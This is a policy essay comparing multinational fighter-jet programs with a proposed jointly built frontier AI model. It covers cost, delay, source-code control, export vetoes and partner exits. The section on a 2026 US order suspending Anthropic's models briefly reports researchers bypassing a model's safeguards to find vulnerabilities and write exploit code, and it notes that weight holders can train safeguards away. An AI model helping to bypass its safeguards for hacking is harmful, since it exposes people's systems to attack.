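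Leicht's plan to buy and break up such companies avoids the problem, because Mistral's researchers would work for the joint laboratory and have no separate employer whose secrets they must protect. But France would lose an independent company and would want something large in return, possibly the laboratory's headquarters. Tan and colleagues propose keeping the companies as national partners. This is easier for ministers to accept, but the companies would still be competing with one another while they are supposed to cooperate on the most valuable part of the work.

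Governments could compensate countries that got less of the core work. OCCAR, an arms procurement organization that Britain, France, Germany and Italy created, aims to balance work across many programs instead of within each one. An AI coalition could put the research team in one country, the largest data center in another and the main testing institute in a third. This wouldn't satisfy every country, because the parts that are easiest to divide are mostly the less prestigious ones. Eurofighter's partners fought hardest over the system design work that taught their engineers the most. A country with a large data center and few researchers would have jobs and computing power, but it would still depend on its partners to build the next model.

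## Whether pooling saves money, and what it costs in time

Countries that develop something together split the bill, but they also increase it by duplicating work, holding more meetings and waiting for one another. Auditors have measured the overruns on the Typhoon and the F-35 in detail, but have had less success separating the cost of collaboration from the ordinary cost of building a difficult aircraft.

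### How a wasteful program can still save money

Suppose a country could develop a fighter alone for 100. Four countries develop it together instead, and their duplicated work and slow decisions double the total to 200. They have wasted 100 between them, yet each pays only 50, half of what it would have paid alone. More generally, if n equal partners run up a joint bill m times the national one, each pays m/n of the solo cost. Collaboration therefore saves each of them money on development as long as m is smaller than n. (The doubling is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not a measurement.)

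Partners can also save on production, because a factory works faster and more cheaply with practice. *The Economics of Smart Defense* considers a hypothetical case in which eight nations bought more than 2,500 combat aircraft of a single type and paid for development only once. Buying from a single supplier would have been cheapest, but the article predicts that the nations would have wanted a multinational program, which is less efficient because partners share out the work and duplicate management.

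The m/n comparison assumes that each country would otherwise have developed the jet itself. Often it would have bought an American one, or done without. A joint program can cost a government less than developing a fighter alone and still cost far more than importing one.

### The Typhoon's bill

In 2011 the National Audit Office compared Britain's forecast spending on the Typhoon with the amounts the government had originally approved. Each cost per aircraft below is the total, including development, divided by the number of aircraft.

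| | Original approval | Forecast in 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | £3.2 billion | £6.7 billion | +107% |
| Production | £13.5 billion | £13.5 billion | None |
| Total | £16.7 billion | £20.2 billion | +20% |
| Aircraft | 232 | 160 | −72 |
| Cost per aircraft | £72 million | £126 million | +75% |
| First delivery | December 1998 | June 2003 | 54 months late |

The 20 percent overrun understates how much costs rose, because Britain kept within its production budget only by buying 72 fewer aircraft than planned. Each one cost about £84 million to build instead of £58 million. Development cost per aircraft tripled, from about £14 million to £42 million, because the total doubled and was spread over fewer aircraft. The defence ministry argued that it could manage with fewer jets because each was more capable than the original design.

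The production estimate was probably too low from the start. Consultants for the National Audit Office compared the Typhoon with the price trend for similar aircraft and found that its production cost was about normal. Fighters have been getting more expensive for decades, whether or not countries build them together. In 2012 prices, Hartley puts the unit cost of the British Hunter at £4.6 million in 1955 and the Typhoon at £72 million, nearly a sixteenfold increase, or roughly 5 percent a year on top of inflation.

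The auditors divided the £3.5 billion overrun by cause:

- About £2.2 billion came from inefficient joint management, obligations to partners, and difficult technology that rigid workshare rules made harder to develop. The auditors said they couldn't split this sum any further.
- About £1 billion was mostly an accounting charge for capital, which grew because the project ran late.
- The remaining £332 million paid for changes to the aircraft's equipment as military needs changed.

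Even so, Britain may have saved money on development. It had a 33 percent share, so its approved £3.2 billion implies a joint budget of about £9.7 billion. If Britain had developed the same jet alone and somehow kept to that budget, it would have paid £3 billion more than the £6.7 billion it did pay. This estimate is rough, because part of Britain's spending may have gone on purely British work, and Britain might have chosen a simpler aircraft on its own. But the auditors concluded that buying expensive equipment jointly is a sensible way to cut costs, provided the partners can make decisions quickly, which the Typhoon partners could not do.

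### How long the Typhoon's partners took

The National Audit Office reported that problems with the joint arrangements caused 22 of the 54 months of delay. It attributed the other 32 to complex technology, a problem the workshare rules made worse. The government had approved full development in November 1987 and expected the first aircraft 133 months later. The joint arrangements alone therefore added about 17 percent to the planned time, and all the causes together added about 41 percent.

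The partners remained slow after the first deliveries. All four countries had to approve upgrades. NETMA suggested deciding within 40 working days, but governments often missed that limit. Some important upgrades took up to seven years to agree on and deliver.

Britain made one ground-attack upgrade to its Typhoons alone and another with its partners, which allows a rough comparison. It asked industry for the national upgrade, for its oldest Typhoons, in June 2004, and the air force declared it ready for combat 49 months later, in July 2008. The request for the joint upgrade, for the next batch, went out in April 2005. In 2011 the auditors expected delivery to begin in June 2012, 86 months after the request. Industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal, and all four countries had to agree on the use of test aircraft. The joint upgrade was also a bigger job, forecast to cost Britain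 £445 million compared with £119 million for the national one, so only part of the 37-month difference is due to collaboration.

Much of the trouble arose because the partners wanted different things. Britain needed a ground-attack aircraft soon, while its partners had no reason to hurry. In 2008–09 the Royal Air Force flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, and none of the other three air forces reached 4,000.

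### What the F-35 cost with one country in charge

The F-35 had a single leader, and its costs rose even faster. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives the Pentagon's estimates for the American program up to December 2023. The 2025 figures come from Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*.

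| Estimate, in billions of dollars | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.4 | 55.2 | 87.4 | 106.6 |
| Procurement | 196.6 | 335.7 | 393.8 | About 426 |
| Total, including military construction | 233.0 | 395.7 | 485.2 | 536.3 |

These estimates include the inflation the Pentagon expects by the time it buys each aircraft, so a delay raises the total even if nothing else changes. But inflation is unlikely to explain a threefold rise in development cost. Unlike Britain with the Typhoon, the United States did not cut its order after 2003. It planned to buy 2,443 jets then and plans to buy 2,470 now.

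The Pentagon finished the F-35's original development program in March 2024, more than ten years late. GAO mainly blames the decision to start building the jet before engineers knew enough about the design. The engineers then had to finish designing and testing it during production. A government developing a jet alone can make the same mistake.

The current upgrade, Block 4, is also late and more expensive than planned. In 2018 the program office planned to deliver 66 improvements, including new weapons and better radar, by 2026. The estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. The office has since decided to deliver a smaller set, in 2031 at the earliest, and to postpone or drop the rest. Reviewers the Pentagon commissioned in 2024 thought many of the improvements wouldn't reach air forces until the mid-2030s.

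Block 4 depends on new computers and software called Technology Refresh 3, which are about three years late and have delayed the jets. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. The contract let the company deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still collect part of its bonus for on-time delivery. According to Breaking Defense, the new system still lacked combat certification in August 2026, so air forces could use the jets delivered over the previous two years only for training.

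Keeping the jets flying costs more than buying them. The Pentagon now expects to spend about $1.93 trillion on the F-35 over its life, down from $2.06 trillion in the previous estimate, partly because of savings measures. It also expects to retire the Air Force version in 2083 instead of 2088, which removes five years of costs. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that American F-35s could carry out all their missions only 25 percent of the time in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2021. The program office wants to raise that share to 65 percent by 2030 by spending an extra $13.7 billion.

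Partners cause some of the F-35's maintenance problems. Users share a common stock of spare parts, and nearly 100 rules govern how they divide the costs of production, support and upgrades. Changing a rule requires the consent of every country it affects. Program officials told GAO that these arrangements limit their flexibility, but this was only one of six problems they listed, along with parts shortages, slow repairs and corrosion. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, values the F-35's 26 million parts at about $31 billion and calls for the Pentagon to track them better.

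The public may learn less about the F-35's costs from now on. GAO completed its next annual audit of production and upgrades in June 2026, but the Pentagon barred publication of the entire report for the first time in more than 20 years (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). Congress's defense committees received copies, but Britain, the program's only top-level partner, did not. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) quotes a British minister's written answer that his department had "not had sight of" it. Partners in an American-led AI project could find it just as hard to learn what they were paying for.

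### How much of the overrun collaboration causes

Programs with no foreign partners have had problems like the F-35's. The US Air Force first planned to buy 750 F-22s and ended up with 187, so each plane's share of the development cost was about four times what was planned. Working alone also didn't get France its fighter much sooner. The Rafale joined the French navy in 2001 and the air force in 2006, while the Typhoon entered service in 2003.

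*Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) tested the common belief that projects become inefficient once they have more than two partners. It found no evidence that more partners made development take longer, either in a small statistical sample or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. Hartley and Braddon admit that poor data made the belief hard to test, and a small sample could easily miss a real effect. They also measured efficiency by development time, so we can infer little about cost from their result.

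This finding is compatible with the 22 months of delay that British auditors blamed on the Typhoon's joint arrangements. A national program avoids arguments among partners, but it may lose just as much time to budget cuts, changes of plan or technical trouble. One government can also cancel or shrink its own project more easily than a joint one, so the national programs left to compare may be the better-run ones.

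The British audit puts an upper limit on how much of the Typhoon's overrun collaboration could have caused. If collaboration caused all of the £2.2 billion and all of the £1 billion capital charge, the total is £3.2 billion, about 19 percent of the original budget. The true figure must be lower, because some of that money went on difficult technology. But the original budget already included some costs of collaboration, such as four assembly lines, which the overrun leaves out, and nobody knows what a purely British Typhoon would have cost.

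### GCAP's three months of stopgap money

GCAP almost ran out of money in 2026 because Britain, one of its three equal partners, hadn't settled its defence budget. Britain was supposed to publish its Defence Investment Plan in 2025, but ministers and generals were still arguing over it the following spring. In April the three countries gave Edgewing a £686 million contract to keep its engineers working until June 30. Britain published the plan that day, with £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years, and the £4.6 billion development contract followed on July 3.

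The delay annoyed Italy, and Japan even more, according to Francis Tusa, a defense analyst quoted in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026). Tusa had heard that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and go to France instead. During the visit, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed a promise to find the money.

The stopgap contract worked, and other joint projects could sensibly copy it. But the British defence ministry is still short of money. Tusa said it had asked for £28 billion for its plan and received £15 billion, of which it still had to find £4.7 billion in that year's budget. It also had to make £10.7 billion in savings.

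The new contract is worth about £3 billion a year, or roughly £1 billion for each country if they split it equally. According to Kington, it pays for the rest of the concept and assessment phase and some detailed design. Most of the spending is therefore still to come, and the partners will need another contract around the beginning of 2028. Britain's £8.6 billion was more than the roughly £6 billion people in the industry had expected. The extra money is good for the schedule, but it may also mean the aircraft is getting more expensive.

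National programs have budget fights too, but in a joint program a fight in one country can delay every partner. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of failing to pay on time in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three partners fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With seven partners it is about 52 percent. A reserve fund or stopgap contract could keep a missed payment from stopping the work.

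### What pooling would save on AI

Development is a small part of a fighter's lifetime cost. It makes up about 18 percent of the £37 billion Britain expected to spend on the Typhoon and less than 6 percent of the total for the F-35, so even a perfectly run partnership can't save much of the total by sharing development alone. A joint AI laboratory would spend a far larger part of its budget on research and training, which partners can share, although heavy use of the finished model could eventually cost more than training.

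Collaboration would probably also inflate the cost of an AI project less than that of a fighter. The Typhoon's partners lost money by spreading engineering work across countries, whereas more than half of Leicht's $500 billion budget is for chips, and Nvidia doesn't charge seven governments more than it would charge one. The AI project's partners could still waste money by putting chips in badly chosen places, or by running several small clusters where one large one would do.

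The partners' most expensive mistake would be to buy the chips and leave them idle. If the chips Leicht describes cost $275–300 billion and stay useful for about four years, they lose roughly $6 billion in value every month. A dispute over who leads the research could waste that much for every month it kept the chips idle. A dispute over an aircraft that is still being designed costs much less, though the partners still have to pay the engineers.

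None of this proves that a joint model is good value. Few middle powers would pay for a frontier laboratory alone, so their choice is between a share of a joint project and buying access to somebody else's model. A fifth of the Blueprint's 2028 cluster would cost about $4.1 billion. That is far less than the cost of the whole cluster, but it is an extra expense for a government that would otherwise have bought access. The government has to decide whether the independence it gains is worth the extra money.

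### What a delay costs in AI

The Typhoon came 54 months late and was still useful when it arrived. A frontier model that late would be hopelessly out of date.

The research group Epoch AI combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, each month of delay leaves a project about 1.2 points further behind the best score. The table applies the Typhoon's delays to an imaginary coalition that plans to match the frontier after 24 months.

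| Assumption | Delay | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Joint arrangements lengthen the project by 17%, as on the Typhoon | 4 months | 5 |
| All causes together lengthen it by 41%, as on the Typhoon | 10 months | 11 |
| Joint arrangements cost the same 22 months as on the Typhoon | 22 months | 26 |

The delays in the table come from one aircraft, and nobody has tested whether they carry over to AI. It is also unclear whether to apply them as percentages or as months. Slow engineering probably adds more time to a long project than to a short one, which favors percentages, but treaties and budget approvals take about as long whatever the partners are building, which favors months. If AI progress speeds up, the partners will lose more points from the same delay.

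If the coalition improved at the same pace as the leaders after its first model, it would stay 10 months behind them. Free open models have sometimes been closer to the frontier than that, so using them could be better. A delay could therefore remove the main reason for building the model, even if the project stayed on budget.

Delays that recur with every model would do the most damage. If member governments took NETMA's suggested 40 working days to approve each model, its release would be delayed by eight weeks. Leicht thinks a frontier model keeps its value for about three months, so more than half of that time would pass before anybody could use it. Governments would do better to agree on safety tests and release conditions in advance, then let the laboratory release any model that met them.

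A late start also delays a program, but only once. GCAP launched in December 2022 and took 43 months to reach its main development contract, although design work continued in the meantime. An AI coalition could move faster, because it can rent computers and hire researchers before it has built anything. But even the small European Future AI Initiative expects about half a year between its launch and the start of work, and a project large enough to reach the frontier would probably take longer.

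## Who controls source code, upgrades and sales

A country that has paid its share of a fighter program and received its aircraft may still need another government's permission to modify or sell them. The F-35's partners accepted this condition in return for an advanced jet. Japan entered GCAP partly to avoid needing such permission.

### What an owner needs besides the aircraft

Programmers write an aircraft's software as source code, which another program translates into machine code, the numbers that the aircraft's computers execute. An owner who receives only the machine code can fly the jet but can't easily see how the software works or change it.

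If an air force wants to fit its own missile to a fighter jet, somebody with the source code has to add the missile's weight and drag to the aircraft's software, along with instructions for giving it a target and releasing it safely. They then have to recompile the software and repeat enough of the tests to show that nothing else has broken.

Mission data, which includes a library of known radars, is a separate problem. A fighter's sensors measure the radar signals around it, including their frequency and the interval between pulses, and its computers compare them with the library. If an enemy changes its radars and nobody updates the library, the jet may misidentify a missile battery as harmless, which puts the pilot in more danger even though the jet flies as well as before.

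F-35 owners also need spare parts, which they draw from a common stock, and the American logistics software used to track those parts and schedule repairs. A shortage of parts can ground a jet within weeks, while a lack of source code may not matter for years, until the owner wants to add a new capability.

### Britain's dispute with Washington

Britain had committed about $2 billion to the F-35's development when it threatened not to buy the aircraft. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain needed enough of the technology to operate and upgrade its jets independently. The British called this "operational sovereignty". American officials were afraid that secrets would leak. The Pentagon's recent proposal to cancel a second engine for the jet, which Rolls-Royce was developing with GE, made the argument worse.

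That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced an agreement in principle that Britain would be able to operate, maintain and upgrade the aircraft as it needed. In December Drayson signed the agreement on production, support and upgrades and said he had received the assurances he wanted. The two governments did not publish those assurances in full.

In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 program's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would withhold the jet's complete source code from every partner, including Britain. An American facility would change the software and send finished updates to all the partners. As the only top-level partner, Britain had won a promise about what it could do with the jet, but the promise evidently didn't include the complete source code, so Britain would still depend on American programmers to fulfill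 it.

The United States had a serious reason to refuse its eight partners the source code, because each copy would give spies another place to look. Shephard Media points out that Russia and China would badly like to learn the F-35's secrets, and that limiting customers' access to the source software reduces the risk that they will.

Partners help prepare their own mission data, but they do the work in the United States. Britain and Australia share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy share another there. Their staff can decide which threats matter most to their own air forces, but they rely on American tools and access to an American base.

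Air Power Asia's *F-35 Restrictions Pushed Tokyo Toward 6th-Gen Fighter Jet* (2026) explains that partners can't add their own weapons to the F-35 independently, because the US government and Lockheed Martin have to approve the work. Approved weapons can still be delayed. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the British Spear 3 missile would not be ready on the jet until the early 2030s, partly because of delays to the F-35's upgrades.

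Israel got better terms than the partners although it hadn't joined the jet's development. Its version, the F-35I, carries Israeli communications equipment, electronic-warfare equipment and weapons, and Israel has a dedicated aircraft for testing changes. As far as the public record shows, the core source code stayed American and the Israeli systems work alongside it. Israel had unusual bargaining power because of its close political ties to Washington and its long record of modifying other countries' aircraft. Its case shows that the restrictions are partly a political choice, but most allies couldn't get the same exception just by asking.

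### The "kill switch" debate

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Europeans began asking whether Washington could also disable their F-35s remotely. An executive at Hensoldt, a German maker of defense electronics, told the newspaper *Bild* that such a "kill switch" was more than a rumor. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy the jet, and Canada reviewed its order.

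Nobody has produced evidence of such a switch. The F-35 Joint Program Office denied that one exists, the Swiss defence ministry said no outsider could remotely block its aircraft, and Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 wasn't a remote-controlled aircraft. These officials all had reasons to reassure the public. Only people with the source code could rule out a hidden function completely, but that is true of any closed software and isn't evidence of a switch.

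The dependence behind the rumor is well documented. The United States could stop sending parts and software, or close the laboratories to foreign staff. Something similar happened on a small scale in Ukraine, where, according to press reports in March 2025, the United States had stopped helping to update the radar jammers on the country's donated F-16s. The jets could still fly, but the jammers would have protected them less reliably as Russian radars changed.

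Such a cutoff would do the most harm in a long war. An air force with full stores could fly its F-35s for some time, and Washington would lose many sales if it abandoned an ally. A government that wants to fight when Washington objects therefore has to plan for a gradual fall in the number of usable jets, but not for the whole fleet being grounded at once.

### The F-2 and freedom of modification

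Japan faced American restrictions long before the F-35. In the 1980s it wanted to design its own replacement for its F-1 fighter. Under American pressure, it agreed instead to develop the F-2, an enlarged version of the American F-16, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as the lead company. Members of Congress worried that Japan would use American technology to build a rival aerospace industry, and in 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement. The United States demanded a guaranteed share of the work and withheld the source code for the F-16's flight controls.

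The F-16, like the Typhoon, needs flight-control software to stay stable. Japan gave the F-2 a wing about a quarter larger than the F-16's, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Japanese engineers had to write their own software. Before the first flight, GAO reported that American officials considered this software the only serious technical obstacle. GAO also put the American share of the work at more than $1 billion. The agreements also kept information from the United States, which had no access to Japanese contractors' cost data.

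The F-2 first flew in 1995, and deliveries of production aircraft began in 2000, according to EurAsian Times' *From Pure Japanese Jet To F-16 Clone*. Japan completed the jet without the withheld code. This added work and risk, but it gave Japanese engineers experience they might not have had otherwise. The jet was expensive, and Japan bought 94 instead of the roughly 130 it had planned.

When Japan began planning the F-2's successor, it wanted freedom of modification, the right and practical ability to change its aircraft without asking anyone else. In July 2020 the defence minister, Taro Kono, named this and low development costs as the two main issues for any agreement with a foreign partner, according to Overt Defense's *Development of F-2 Replacement To Emphasize Freedom Of Modification* (2020). The Institute of Geoeconomics' *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan* traces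 the demand to "bitter experiences" with the F-2 and with importing F-35s instead of making them under license. Japan also wanted room for future equipment and a domestic industry that could maintain the jet.

American companies tried to meet these demands. The War Zone's *Lockheed Offers Japan Access To F-35 Code* describes a reported offer to release portions of the F-35's source code so that Japanese companies could add their own components to a new fighter. The US government would have had to approve the release. Rubinstein (2019), in *Japan's Future Fighter Program and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, warned of many other obstacles to cooperation. Japan later chose Lockheed Martin to help integrate the jet's systems, but Burton notes that this was a transaction with a company and did not make Washington a partner in the program. In 2022 Japan merged its project with Britain's and Italy's.

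The right to modify an aircraft is of little use if every change affects the software that keeps it flying. GCAP's designers are therefore trying to separate that software from the aircraft's other systems. The British minister James Heappey said in 2023 that engineers should fully integrate only the systems critical to flight safety and make everything else easy to replace. According to Airforce Technology, Herman Claesen of BAE Systems told Parliament that the software would depend less on particular hardware, which would make later changes simpler. If this works, Japan could add a missile or a new radar library without retesting the flight controls.

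In *'LEAP' Forward*, a King's College London paper, Patalano and Watkins (2024) see this ability to add technology throughout the jet's life as one of GCAP's main attractions. But each national change needs its own tests, and the more the three versions differ, the less the countries can share spare parts and upgrades. A partner that makes full use of its freedom to change the jet will therefore gradually end up paying for a national aircraft.

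### Sharing technology within GCAP

The GCAP countries agreed to share technology because none of them can modify a system it doesn't understand. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Reuters that Italy had removed all its barriers to sharing and Japan almost all, but that Britain was much more reluctant. He called this selfishness a mistake. Britain's defence ministry rejected the charge and cited GCAP as an example of its cooperation with partners on advanced technology.

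Neither government published a list of what Italy had asked for, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Both positions are plausible. British companies spent years and public money on Tempest before Japan joined, and some of their technology may come from American programs, in which case Washington would have to approve its release. But Italy pays an equal share and could reasonably expect more than the "black boxes" it received with the F-35.

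The partners have since set up Edgewing, whose engineers must combine the three countries' knowledge. In June 2026, Britain and Japan also announced a technology and defense partnership. Japan.co.jp's *UK-Japan Tech Defense Pact Pushes the Future Fighter Forward* (2026) treats the partnership as a test of whether GCAP's members can share technology and still protect their secrets. Neither step publicly settles Crosetto's complaint, because the countries haven't disclosed which source code each will receive.

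They also haven't explained how Edgewing's final say over the design fits with each country's freedom to change its own jets. A sensible arrangement would leave flight controls to Edgewing and let each country alter weapons and mission data. The difficult cases would be those in between, such as a new national sensor that might need more electrical power and cooling, which would affect the whole aircraft.

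According to an Air Power Asia headline, an anonymous Japanese source claimed that GCAP offered "unlimited access". That is too optimistic while Italy's complaint has not been publicly resolved. But Japan is in a much better position than it was with the F-2, because it helps write the software from the start and no partner can give it only the finished version.

### Partner vetoes over sales

A joint aircraft contains parts from every partner, so any partner's government can usually stop an export by refusing a license for its own parts. In March 2018, for example, Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum to buy 48 Typhoons from Britain, in addition to the 72 it had already bought. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia that autumn, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. German companies make the Typhoon's center fuselage, so Britain couldn't supply the new jets without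 German consent.

Germany blocked the sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for more than five years. In July 2023, Chancellor Olaf Scholz was still ruling out approving it soon. In January 2024, his foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said Germany would no longer block the sale because Saudi air defenses had shot down Houthi missiles heading for Israel. By then the Saudis had reportedly asked France about buying Rafales, which need no German license.

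Germany also resisted selling Typhoons to Turkey. It dropped its objection in July 2025, and in October Britain signed an £8 billion deal to supply 20 jets. During the delay, BAE's factory at Warton was running out of Typhoons to assemble, because exports were blocked and the Royal Air Force had placed no new orders. Much of the harm from Germany's decision therefore fell on British workers.

Germany had a defensible reason for its veto. Saudi Arabia was bombing Yemen with aircraft that included Typhoons, and a government that helps make a weapon shares some responsibility for its use. The veto was a commercial problem because buyers couldn't predict Germany's decision. Germany changed its mind because of events in the Middle East that a sales contract could not have anticipated.

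GCAP's partners have tried to prepare for this problem. Before 2024, Japan largely banned exports of lethal weapons, which would have made the jet very hard to sell. In 2024 it approved exports of the fighter to third countries under certain conditions, including a cabinet decision, according to Overt Defense's *Japan Publishes Global Combat Air Programme Fighter Export Guidelines* (2024). Britain and Italy may therefore be able to sell the jet abroad, but a future Japanese cabinet could still refuse a particular buyer.

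### The order that cut off Fable 5

Export controls are laws that let a government forbid the transfer of a technology abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to AI models that people were already using over the internet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the US had used export controls this way.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and initially went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, the company received a US government order to suspend both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access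 to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and violations carried financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Unable to check nationality, Anthropic shut off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested weaker models, including competitors', and found that they could do the same. The administration accused the company of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five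 other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this.

Allied governments had no part in the decision. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied for a British exemption, but a source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). American officials indicated that they would probably lift the restrictions for everybody or nobody. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" broader access to advanced models, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The report's sources couldn't yet say whether the partners would be countries or companies.

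Americans regained access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, first. On June 26 the government approved it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

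Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. This gave the government more influence over later releases, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

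The shutdown also damaged the American offer to allies. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said officials no longer seemed to care about the strategy behind the AI exports program. A foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 lost the model within hours, which is much closer to a kill switch than anything publicly documented about the F-35.

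The order's legality is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent one company a letter saying it needed a license. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but covered nearly all foreigners. The essay also argues that answering a question over the internet may not export anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the order ended. Governments that rely on American models can't count on such a case to protect them, because a court may take months to rule on a shutdown that took an evening.

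### The layers of control over an AI model

The same legal essay distinguishes between access to a model, to its weights and to its source code. This also matters to countries that want to build a model together, because each kind of access gives them a different kind of control.

| Layer | Closest match on a fighter | What a country can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | None | Use the model until the supplier or its government stops it |
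| Weights | The aircraft with its machine code | Run the model on its own computers and adapt it |
| Training code and data | Source code and test records | Study how developers made the model and repeat the work |
| Ability to retrain | Design team, test aircraft and factory | Make a new model |
| Security updates | Mission data and software updates | Respond to new attacks |
| Consent to release or license | Export approval | Help decide who else gets the model |

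A country that held Fable 5's weights in a domestic data center could have kept the model running through June 2026. Doing so might have broken its license, but the US government could not have switched off the country's computers through Anthropic's servers.

Weights also give their holder more freedom than an F-35 owner gets from machine code. Engineers can adjust the weights by training a finished model further on new examples, such as Japanese medical records, without the original training code. They can also use the model to generate training examples for a smaller one. Both methods build on abilities that somebody else's training run produced.

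Making the next model is much harder. The weights are the result of training, but nobody can read the developers' trade secrets from them. A new model usually has a different size or structure, so its developers can't simply continue training the old weights. They need the training code and data, people who know how to use them, and far more computing power.

A partner with a modest data center can use and adapt its copy of a model for years without being able to train a replacement. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fill just over ten chips, and two servers with eight chips each can run the model. Training takes more memory because it also stores corrections and running averages for each weight. By a common rule of thumb, it needs 16 bytes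 per weight, so retraining the whole model takes about 6.5 terabytes, or at least 81 chips. Engineers often need fewer because they can adjust only a small part of the model. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for the original training run.

Members of a joint laboratory should get the training code, the data and the experiment records along with the weights. Even then, code that a member's own engineers have never used could prove useless in an emergency. A government could test for this fairly cheaply by having its engineers train a small model from the shared materials without help from the core team. If they fail, the country has a copy of the model and a right to modify it, but lacks the practical ability that Japan demanded for its fighter.

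Security updates are another reason a country needs more than the weights. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, just as armies keep changing their radars. Anthropic could train a new filter in under three weeks because it had the staff, the computers and a detailed understanding of its model. A country that had only received the weights would have to build its own filter or wait for the laboratory to send one. If its relations with the laboratory were bad, it might have to use an unsafe model or go without one.

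Letting each country modify the model also creates a risk for the other members. Engineers who hold a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and somebody could then use that copy to attack computers anywhere. Japan's choice of missile for its fighters poses no such risk to Italy. A joint project could let each country adapt the model to its own language and services while requiring common tests before anybody changes the safeguards. Every copy would also need good protection against theft, because each one is another target for spies, as with the F-35's source code.

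A veto on sales is harder to enforce once every member has the model's weights. Germany could enforce its veto on Typhoon sales because nobody could finish the jets without German parts. A member with a complete copy of a model could license it to a foreign government without its partners' consent. The partners' veto would depend on a treaty and on penalties for breaking it, such as withholding the next model.

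The rules should be stricter for decisions that members can't reverse. If members sell access through their own servers, they can cut off a customer that abuses the model, so a majority vote may be enough to approve new customers. They could agree in advance on a list of acceptable countries, to spare buyers the uncertainty that Saudi Arabia faced with Germany. Publishing the weights is permanent because nobody can recall the copies, so it makes sense to require every founder's consent, even though one cautious government could then keep the model closed.

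## What happens when a partner leaves

A government that keeps losing arguments about cost, design or exports can leave a joint program, and its partners can sometimes force it out. The damage to the remaining partners depends mostly on how far the work has progressed and who holds the design drawings.

### France leaves before the design is settled

*Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie, 2025), an official history from the Royal Air Force's historical branch, describes the talks that Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain began in 1983. France wanted a light jet that could fly from aircraft carriers and use a new French engine. It also wanted a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The others wanted a heavier, more powerful aircraft and shared control. In August 1985, Britain, Germany and Italy signed an agreement in Turin without France, and Spain joined them a few weeks later.

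When France left, the remaining countries had lost time and had spent two years bargaining down the aircraft's weight. The Turin agreement kept a limit of 9.75 tonnes. Five months later, the companies calculated that a jet meeting all the air forces' requirements would weigh about 10.5 tonnes. The dispute over weight then continued among the remaining countries, with Germany defending the limit to hold down costs.

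Ritchie still concludes that the project probably benefited from the split, because five countries would have been harder to manage than four and losing a leading member later would have done far more harm. France paid much more for the Rafale than it had expected, but had a simpler program to run. Ritchie's account is British and based on British records, so it may be unfair to the French negotiators, but its point about timing doesn't depend on who was to blame.

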